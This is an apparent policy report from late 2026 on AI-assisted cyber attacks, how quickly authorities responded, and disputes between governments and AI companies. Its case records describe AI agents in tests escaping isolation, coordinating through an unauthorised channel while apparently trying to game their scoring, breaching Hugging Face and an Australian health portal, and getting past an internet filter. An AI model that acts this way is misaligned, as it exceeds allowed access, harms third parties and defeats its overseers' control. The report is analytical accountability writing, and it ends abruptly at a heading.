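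It is unclear whether agencies can keep to the directive. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, so staff could spend less time on minor repairs and more on urgent ones. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

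According to FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, agencies do not have to meet the time limits in the directive CISA issued on 10 June until 7 December 2026. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would more than double in those six months. FedRAMP also brought forward its own deadline for cloud companies by about six months, because many still scanned their systems only once a month. With monthly scans, an average of 15 days pass before anyone looks for a new flaw, five times as long as a three-day limit allows.

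### Old weaknesses, faster attackers

In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to try to hack into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. Claude exaggerated or invented some findings, and having to check them slowed the attackers down. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it used the case to argue that defenders need AI like its own.

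Anthropic noticed the suspicious activity in mid-September because the attackers were using its service. It spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign, while closing accounts and informing victims and authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company could have noticed.

Attacks of that kind became common enough within a year that the NCSC issued guidance on 24 November 2026 about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that sets a group of AI agents to look for weaknesses in a network. Security professionals developed these tools to test their own organisations' defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that attackers have combined them with open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The security company Infrawatch found such frameworks on 8,105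 computers, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC had seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with some victims losing services and others suffering intrusions. Victims of AI-assisted attacks in 2026 include the UK benefits department. The attackers had mostly used weaknesses such as default passwords and badly configured systems, and had not needed new flaws or even known flaws that victims had failed to patch. But the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

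The usual measure of time to exploit doesn't apply to these weaknesses, because there is no patch to count from. An organisation could leave a default password in place for years without harm as long as nobody tried it. In effect, it was relying on attackers having too little time to look everywhere. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports an NCSC warning that tools can now find within minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. Here AI shortens the decision window from years to minutes without any advance in hacking technique.

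Faster patching would do little against such attacks. The remedy is to change default passwords, which an organisation can do in minutes, before any attack begins. The NCSC also recommends limiting how many requests an account can make, which slows automated attackers, and planting decoys that no legitimate user would touch. Decoys give early warning of an intruder and waste the attacker's time, giving defenders longer to respond.

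The attacks reported in the field differ sharply from those in the newest tests. In Zero Energy, the models devised new techniques against a hardened network, whereas the attackers in the NCSC's reports used cheap models against neglected networks. Criminals have little reason to pay for the best model while easy targets remain. The NCSC's annual report covers the year before September's rise in AI-assisted attacks. In that year, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts (ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*). If organisations fix their basic security, attackers will have more reason to use the abilities that the tests measure.

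### Whether AI helps defenders more

There is a good case that AI will eventually favour defenders. A software company has its own source code, can search it for as long as it likes and can repair a flaw before selling the product. Customers then have no patch to install, and attackers have to look for flaws that the company's AI missed. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models.

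Software already in use is a harder case, because finding a flaw first helps only if customers install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. A patch also alerts attackers to the flaw. If AI helps companies find twice as many flaws, their customers have twice as many patches to install, and busy IT departments will postpone more of them. CISA officials say that AI is greatly increasing the pace of discovery and that defenders "are already struggling to keep up".

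The time defenders have depends partly on how soon attackers get equally good AI. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders can therefore expect a head start of roughly four to seven months at most over attackers who rely on open models. Giving only selected defenders access to a model before its general release can lengthen that head start, while stolen or illegally resold access shortens it.

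If a full fix takes the median 43 days, four months (about 120 days) leaves about 77 days to find a flaw and write the patch. Many organisations take much longer than the median, and they left 74% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list without a full fix in 2025. Those vulnerabilities were already public and in use by attackers, so a few months' warning about a flaw that nobody has exploited yet is unlikely to produce a better result.

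Defenders could also use AI to install patches and block attacks, but they have more to lose from its mistakes. A hospital's staff cannot risk an AI crashing its computers, whereas an attacker who causes a crash can move on to another hospital. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC's Dave Chismon calls it an "inconvenient truth" that automated defence might struggle to keep up with AI attacks. He sees organisational politics as the main obstacle, since a security team has to persuade the rest of the organisation that its automated actions will not disrupt the business.

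The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to rank defensive actions by risk and automate the safest first. Many of the safest actions only advise a person, so they speed up detection and decisions, but someone must still carry out the response. The NCSC also has a more ambitious plan called Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents that would find weaknesses and block malicious websites across the country. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense* reports that the NCSC expects "significant delivery challenges".

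Whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage is likely to vary between organisations. A cloud company that controls its own software can repair it for all its customers at once. An energy company may depend on machinery that was never meant to go online and that it cannot patch without stopping work. AI could make the cloud company much safer and leave the energy company more exposed. Public authorities that run old systems may then have to buy protection from the companies that can respond fastest.

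The next test of the defenders' head start will come when open models match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. A lag of four to seven months would bring such models between January and April 2027. The NCSC uses a range of four to six months and also expects them during 2027. By then, US agencies would have worked under their new patching limits for one to four months.

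## Case records: how long authorities took to respond in 2026

Several break-ins in 2026 have enough publicly recorded dates to time each stage of the response. In three cases, the intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing. In two more, the British and Canadian governments believe that attackers used AI against government systems. In the water utility example, the authority lost most of its time before it knew about the intrusion. The dates show how much time real authorities lost before they knew, and how much they lost by deliberating.

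### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The model was searching for answers during an OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI says the model did not reach any personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed the warning to a publicly available address.

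Emails and text messages that became public in November give more of the dates. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email on Friday 11 September and confirmed the breach the following Monday. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Detecting the breach therefore took up to 55 days, and giving notice of it took another 29. For the first 32 days, OpenAI did not know that its agents were breaking into other organisations' systems. It found out on 20 July, when it traced that month's attack on Hugging Face to them. It then searched its records for similar incidents and found the Medicare breach within about three weeks.

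Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Services Australia might never have noticed on its own. Without the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI might not have searched its records when it did, and the agency might still not know.

Kwon said OpenAI had waited to send the email because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Waiting can be sensible, since a vague warning may lead an agency to shut down a service for no reason. But Services Australia could have checked its own portal without knowing why the model had gone there, and it took only a weekend to confirm the breach after reading the email. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information.

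Public bodies accounted for a smaller share of the delay, 26 of the 110 days between the breach and the hearing. By 27 September, 17 days after OpenAI's email, a parliamentary committee had called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). The hearing took place nine days later, with Kwon appearing in place of OpenAI's chief executive. If public bodies had worked twice as fast, the hearing could have taken place 13 days earlier, compared with 29 days earlier if OpenAI had sent its email on the day it logged the breach.

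Nine days is still a long time for an agency's warning to reach the prime minister's office. The delay did no known harm here, because the model had taken only statistics and there was probably no intruder left to stop. The same delay could be disastrous during an ongoing attack. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed in AISI's hardest test, an attacker could complete 14 consecutive break-ins in nine days.

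OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, including at least five Australian government websites. It is reviewing its tests back to November 2025. Information Age reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. A government could not do this search without OpenAI's cooperation, because OpenAI holds the records. Anthropic told the same hearing that it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites, and the committee had to rely on Anthropic's own search for this too. Governments therefore depend on AI companies both to detect incidents and to report them.

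### Hugging Face and the US government sites

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began on 11 July and was over by 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. This was a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

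METR, which investigated independently, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI's test calculated their scores. OpenAI had given the agents a cyber security test, so they were already looking for weaknesses when they left the test environment.

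No government could have stopped this attack by deciding faster. An authority that acted the moment Hugging Face made its announcement would still have been three days late. Only OpenAI could have cut the attack short by switching off the agents, but it did not know they had escaped. Hugging Face could have blocked them only on its own systems.

Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation about two months after the Hugging Face attack. On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) reports that the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The disclosure cannot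 have prompted the inquiry, so the inquiry does not count as an 81-day response to the attack.

In a third set of incidents, OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI had disclosed this by 25 September, but the Associated Press dated the probing only to the summer. If that means June to August, the public learned of it 25 to 116 days later. The agencies may have learned sooner, as Services Australia did when it received the email roughly two weeks before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public.

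OpenAI was much quicker to report a later incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and described the incident within five days, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). This suggests that much of the earlier delay was avoidable. But OpenAI already knew by then that its agents could escape, and it was under heavy political pressure to disclose such incidents, so a company that has not yet had a scandal may still take months.

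### The British benefits department

The attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits, hit the department's own systems, so it did not have to wait for a company's email. *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that the DWP detected the incident on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026 and confirmed on Saturday that it was deliberate. In between, the department took down almost all its public online services as a precaution, following what Prime Minister Andy Burnham called "a well-rehearsed plan".

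Sources differ on the day of the DWP cyber attack. LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* dates both the detection and the shutdown to Thursday. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) puts the attack on Friday, as does the government's answer to an MP in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Most likely, the department found the problem on Thursday evening and announced it on Friday. The difference would not matter in the Medicare case, but here it determines whether containment took a few hours or most of a day. An attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run takes about 15 hours, so it might succeed if containment took most of a day but fail if it took a few hours.

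The record also doesn't show when the attack began, which is a bigger gap. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November about the speed of the activity "when the attack became apparent", which leaves open how long the intruders had been inside. The department was very fast if they got in on Thursday, but if they had been there for a month, detection took far longer than everything else, and the shutdown may have come after they had what they wanted. The department has found no evidence that customer data was lost, although some affected systems held personal data.

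The evidence that attackers used AI is also thin. Burnham first said the speed and nature of the attack indicated AI tools, and later in the same answer said he was "confirming" it (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). He did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. Downing Street used the more cautious wording. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears as Andy Burnham Calls for* (2026) cautions against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding. Hackers have used automated tools for decades, so speed alone is weak evidence of AI. This case is therefore better evidence about how a prepared authority responds than about how much AI shortens the time available to respond.

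Switching off the services was quick, but restoring them took much longer. The platform for Universal Credit, a benefit that 8.4 million people receive, came back on 2 December, six days after the attack. New claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person rather than online, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack on Work and Pensions*. The state pension and child maintenance platforms were back about a week after the attack, but other services had not yet been restored.

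The slow recovery was partly deliberate. The Department for Work and Pensions explains in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* that restoring services too quickly could create a much bigger risk for customers. Regular payments, about 2.5 million a day worth £1.3 billion, continued throughout. The department could therefore disconnect its websites without leaving pensioners short of money, which made the decision to shut them down much easier. A hospital or a power company could not shut down as safely.

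A quick shutdown also gives attackers some of the disruption they may want. If an authority can protect itself only by disconnecting, an intrusion caught within hours can still interrupt its services for a week. With cheap AI tools, an attacker could try this every month. The authority would pass the response-time test each time, but its services would be down for about a quarter of the year.

### Canada's export permits

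The Canadian government learned on 25 November of a breach in its system for export permit applications, including those for military goods, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026). The ministry took the system offline, applied and tested protective measures, and restored it on 28 November. It told the public on 30 November. By 2 December it had contacted all of the approximately 4,600 affected individuals and organisations and had counted about 125,000 affected documents, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Canada Says 125,000 Documents Affected in Breach of Export Permit System* (2026).

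The ministry restored the system in three days, about half the time DWP took to restore its first major service. But the permit portal is much smaller than a national benefits system. It handled just over 5,700 applications in 2025, nearly 3,500 of them for munitions.

Canada was probably slow to detect the breach, but how slow is unclear. Engadget's *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system* quotes a statement from the office of the government's chief information officer, which said it had detected unauthorised activity on government networks over the past several weeks, apparently by attackers using AI tools. Intruders may have spent weeks in the permit system before anyone noticed, or officials may have known for weeks about attacks elsewhere in the government and found this one within hours. Defence24's *Canada* (2026) supports a version in between, in which officials had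 been monitoring suspicious activity for several weeks before they discovered the breach.

If officials did have weeks of warning that somebody was attacking government networks, the delay was partly in the decision stage, when they had to decide whether to take vulnerable systems offline before finding an intruder in them. After the breach, the government warned that it might temporarily take some public websites offline to patch them. Doing so earlier might have protected the permit system, but it would have interrupted services that nobody had attacked.

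### Where the time went

The table divides each response into the four stages. In the Medicare and Hugging Face cases, an inquiry counts as the government's response, because the agents had finished before any public authority heard about them. In the British and Canadian cases, the shutdown and recovery count as the response. Readers can therefore compare stages within a row, but not totals between rows.

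| Incident (figures in days) | Detection | Notice | Decision | Execution | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, from 18 June | Up to 55 | 29 | 17, until the committee called the company heads | 9, until the hearing | Detection |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Up to 5 | 0, because the victim told the public | Up to 57, until the Senate inquiry | Inquiry only just begun in September | Decision |
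| US government sites, from summer | 25 to 116, including notice | Counted under detection | No dated step | No dated step | Probably detection or notice |
| UK benefits department, start unknown | Unknown | 0, because it ran the systems | Less than 1 | Less than 1 to shut down; 6 to restore the first major service | Recovery, unless detection took longer |
| Canadian permit system, start unknown | Unknown, possibly weeks | 0, because it ran the system | Counted under execution | 3, until the system was back | Possibly detection |

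The Medicare case clearly supports the view that late detection and notice cause more delay than government deliberation. Detection and notice together took 84 days, more than three times as long as everything the government and parliament did before the hearing. The US government sites probably fit the same pattern. In the British and Canadian cases, no company had to give notice, and too little is known about detection to say which stage was slowest.

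Hugging Face is an exception only if the response was meant to hold OpenAI to account or prevent a repetition. For those purposes, most of the delay was the government's, since the Senate inquiry began nearly two months after the announcement. Those two months did not prolong the attack. The delay that mattered for stopping the agents was OpenAI's failure to notice what they were doing during the attack. Which stage is slowest therefore depends on what the response is meant to achieve.

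Response times also need to be compared with the time available to prevent harm. In the Hugging Face case, the authorities had at most two days to stop the attack and heard about it after five, which was too late. In the Medicare case, nobody has identified any lasting harm, so the 84-day response was very slow but not necessarily too late. DWP may have acted in time, if the intruders really took no personal data. Canada's response came too late to prevent a breach that affected 125,000 documents.

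Five incidents are far too few to measure an average, and they are not a random sample. They leave out undetected break-ins, which have the longest detection times. The Medicare breach would have gone undetected if OpenAI had not searched its records. Detection is therefore probably slower than these cases suggest.

However, this selection of cases could exaggerate how late notice usually comes. Most of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI warned have not made headlines. The Medicare case did, partly because OpenAI's long delay turned a leak of statistics into a political scandal. Journalists have much less to write about when a company reports a minor incident within a day. A complete list of OpenAI's warnings, with the date of each incident, would show whether a month's delay was typical.

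There is also no comparison group of similar incidents without AI. Services Australia may take just as long to notice a human intruder, in which case the 55 days reflect weak monitoring that has little to do with AI. Recovery was already slow after some attacks on British companies in 2025, which provide a rough comparison. LBC's *‘Serious cyber incident’ forced DWP to take down online systems* reports that Marks & Spencer stopped online sales for about six weeks and that Jaguar Land Rover halted production for five. DWP restored its main platforms in about a week, but it may have caught its attackers earlier, so the difference doesn't show that AI-enabled attacks are easier to recover from.

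### Hours to disconnect, years to legislate

DWP could act within hours because it was switching off its own websites and needed nobody else's agreement. Governments take far longer when they have to decide what AI companies may do. Satariano and Kang report in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gathered senior officials outside Brussels in September 2026 to discuss AI. Some wanted to promote the technology, while others worried about its dangers. By the end of the month, the Commission had not decided whether to regulate more strictly.

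The New York Times article draws on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, who describe the gap between policy and technology as one of the widest ever. Darren Jones, a British MP who worked on technology policy in the previous government, said that governments think in "years, not weeks or months". The interviewees are well informed, but they offer impressions rather than measurements, and people who think governments are coping may be less eager to talk to a reporter.

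Delays can continue after a law passes. The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of 60 scientists to advise on the most capable models and their risks, but the members were appointed only in June 2026, 22 months after the act entered into force. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later, so a regulator seeking the panel's advice on it would have had to ask people who had barely started. Gabriele Mazzini, one of the act's main authors, told reporters that politicians had wanted to pass the law first and think about implementation later.

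The American bill on safety testing stalled even though the warning came early. On the day Representative Lori Trahan read Anthropic's warning about Mythos, she crossed the floor of the House to speak to Jay Obernolte, a Republican colleague who drafted the bill with her. By September, dozens of other proposals on AI safety and security had also stalled, despite reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had hacked other organisations on their own.

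Congress's delay is the best evidence that late notice does not explain every slow response. Congress had a public warning from the developer, followed by several incidents, and still had not voted after five months. By comparison, OpenAI took less than three months to discover and report the Medicare breach. Faster notice can help an agency that already has the power to act, such as Services Australia, but it does much less for a legislature that has not decided what to do.

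The British government has a similar problem with preventing attacks. It can disconnect a department's services in hours, but has spent years failing to make them secure enough to stay online. In January it admitted that it could not meet its target of protecting all government organisations from known vulnerabilities by 2030. A separate plan to protect the wider economy was repeatedly delayed, and when DWP was attacked, officials were aiming to publish it on 9 December. Martin reports that Burnham responded to the attack by ordering a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

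AISI also warned Burnham about the longer term. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026), the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this trend was accelerating. They thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but described themselves as "highly uncertain". They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

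The letter carries some weight because AISI tests the newest models itself and has no product to sell. It is still a judgement about the future, and the attack on DWP does not confirm it. When attackers use AI tools to break into a website, people still control the AI, whereas the directors were worried about AI that people can no longer control. The Hugging Face attack is closer to their concern because the agents there did something that OpenAI neither intended nor noticed.

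Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs and published it the day after its date, so the top of government noticed it almost immediately. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he also told MPs the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Apart from setting up a cabinet committee, he mainly responded by seeking an international agreement through the G20, a group of major economies that the UK will chair in 2027. Its leaders are due to meet in November of that year, and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until then to act. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will have grown eightfold by the time they meet.

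## Case records: governments and AI companies contesting control

A slow government loses power to an AI company only if the delay lets the company get what it wants and the government can't reverse the outcome later. Several decisions and disputes in 2026 offer evidence on both points. AI companies chose who could use their most dangerous models, and the US government mostly let them. When it opposed a company, it could stop a product within hours and drop a supplier within days, although a court later ruled that some of its actions were illegal.

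### Choosing who gets a dangerous model

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. None is a public authority, as ten are companies and the other is the Linux Foundation, a non-profit.

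The choice of partners affects whose software gets repaired first. If a hospital runs a partner's software, the model may find a flaw in it months before attackers do, while a hospital with a different supplier may have to wait. An elected government might have given priority to power grids or allied countries, but US law left the choice to Anthropic.

By 1 December 2026, some public bodies could use a newer version, Mythos 5.2, on a part of Amazon's cloud that handles sensitive US government work. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), a public cyber security team must first pass Anthropic's verification programme. A government team therefore needs Anthropic's approval to use one of the best tools for finding flaws in government systems.

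OpenAI made similar choices about GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber security, the highest in its own safety framework. It began giving Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to extend access to paying customers within days, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reports that only a small group of testers, whom OpenAI had picked, would get the full cyber capabilities.

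There is no sign that the US government had asked for a different decision in either case, so neither shows a company defeating a government. The government had its own testing scheme, which Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as voluntary and run by the National Security Agency under an executive order of 2 June. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) adds that the benchmarking process is classified. Officials can learn what a model can do before its release if the developer agrees, but outsiders cannot check their judgement.

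### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Each promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and to make sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor must check that these controls work.

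The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Trump's officials called the promises "morally binding". The Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that break them, but did not specify what they would be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves.

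The accord could shorten the time it takes to detect a breach, but it leaves notification to the company. If an auditor discovered that a company's agents had broken into a ministry's website, the auditor would tell the board committee and the company would repair its controls, but the accord would not require anyone to tell the ministry. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI took 29 days to give notice.

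The accord was not a victory for the companies over a government that wanted stricter rules, since one of the signatories was asking for such rules and the government was not. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for regulation of all US frontier AI companies, while the Trump administration has favoured growth. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it "may make sense" to turn the accord's promises into law over time. Chesterman observes, however, that companies increasingly accept the need for regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

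The companies may also settle the details before any legislature does. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a standards body, which they plan to launch by early 2027. It would define, among other things, how companies report incidents. A parliament could overrule the body later, but by then companies and auditors would have built their procedures around its standards.

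### The Pentagon and Claude

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

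On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department or its partners. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the department would be calling the same company both a risk and essential. Anthropic refused, and at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

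The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each label in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the first label. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising the government, and had not given Anthropic a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law did not cover Anthropic's conduct. The department could still choose another supplier, but it could not impose such broad penalties.

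On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second label by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the case depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but thought the department could still reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed.

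Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot interfere with Claude once it is running in a national security system, cannot see directly how the department uses it, and can enforce its two limits only through the contract. The appeals court, by contrast, stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. Both can be true, because a company that cannot interfere with an installed model still decides how to train the next one. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

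The main legal question is what the word "manipulate" covers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took it to include arranging, operating or controlling a product. Anthropic replies that this reading would extend a law aimed at hostile foreigners to practically every government contractor. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, also thought the law did not cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

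Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably hear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

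For now, the department has won the right to exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' defence work. But it has not made Anthropic give up the two restrictions, and the appeals ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic estimates that the ban has cost it billions of dollars. It could evidently survive the loss, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, about 400 times the maximum value of its two-year contract with the department.

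The department may not have gained much freedom by changing suppliers. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Yet OpenAI says its defence contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department accepted limits that closely resemble those over which it blacklisted Anthropic, although the exact terms may give OpenAI less control than Anthropic wanted.

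### Dependence in both directions

A government that adopts a commercial model can work faster but may then find the supplier hard to replace. The Pentagon continued to use Claude in the Iran war after its talks with Anthropic collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, reports that US forces had also used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Neither report estimates how much time Claude saved.

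The government contractor Booz Allen says one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, containing 138 code repositories, for security flaws in 12 days. It says reviews of this size used to take a larger team several months, unwire.hk reports. Booz Allen sells such services, and nobody appears to have repeated the review without AI to compare the results. The claim also covers only the search for flaws.

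Faster searching for vulnerabilities can leave the staff who check and repair them with more work than they can handle. Some participants in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many the participants repaired. If each repair took an hour, repairing them all would take 72 people a year of 1,800 working hours. Anthropic expects confirming flaws to become a bottleneck and advises managers to assign more staff to checking and repairs.

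The time needed to leave a supplier is a good measure of dependence on it. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, but the department could not stop using Claude that quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the department required Anthropic to continue providing Claude for up to six months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September officials expected to have moved all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. In the terms of the response-time test, execution would then have taken about seven months from Trump's order, compared with days for the decision.

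Anthropic could not have used those seven months to cripple the department, because it had no access to the installed models. Amodei had also offered to help with the move. But the company could have refused to provide newer versions, and old versions lose their value quickly. If time horizons double every four months, a military model that isn't replaced for seven months ends up with less than a third of the newest models' time horizon.

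Dependence also gives the government an argument in court. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the blacklisting while it considered the case. According to the Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the supply of vital AI during a war. The more essential a model becomes to the armed forces, the more reluctant judges may be to stop the government from pressuring its maker.

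The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration, thinks the department was right to worry. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the department cannot plan operations reliably if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a sound reason to choose another supplier or use several, but a weaker reason to forbid defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on matters unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's original order did.

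The department is still interested in what Anthropic can build, despite their legal dispute. In May, its technology chief, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" and said the whole government was dealing with it. Judge Lin noted in August that officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on the model in a range of sensitive settings. When asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael ruled out its use in war and supply chain activities, which leaves room for other uses.

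### Eighteen days without Fable 5

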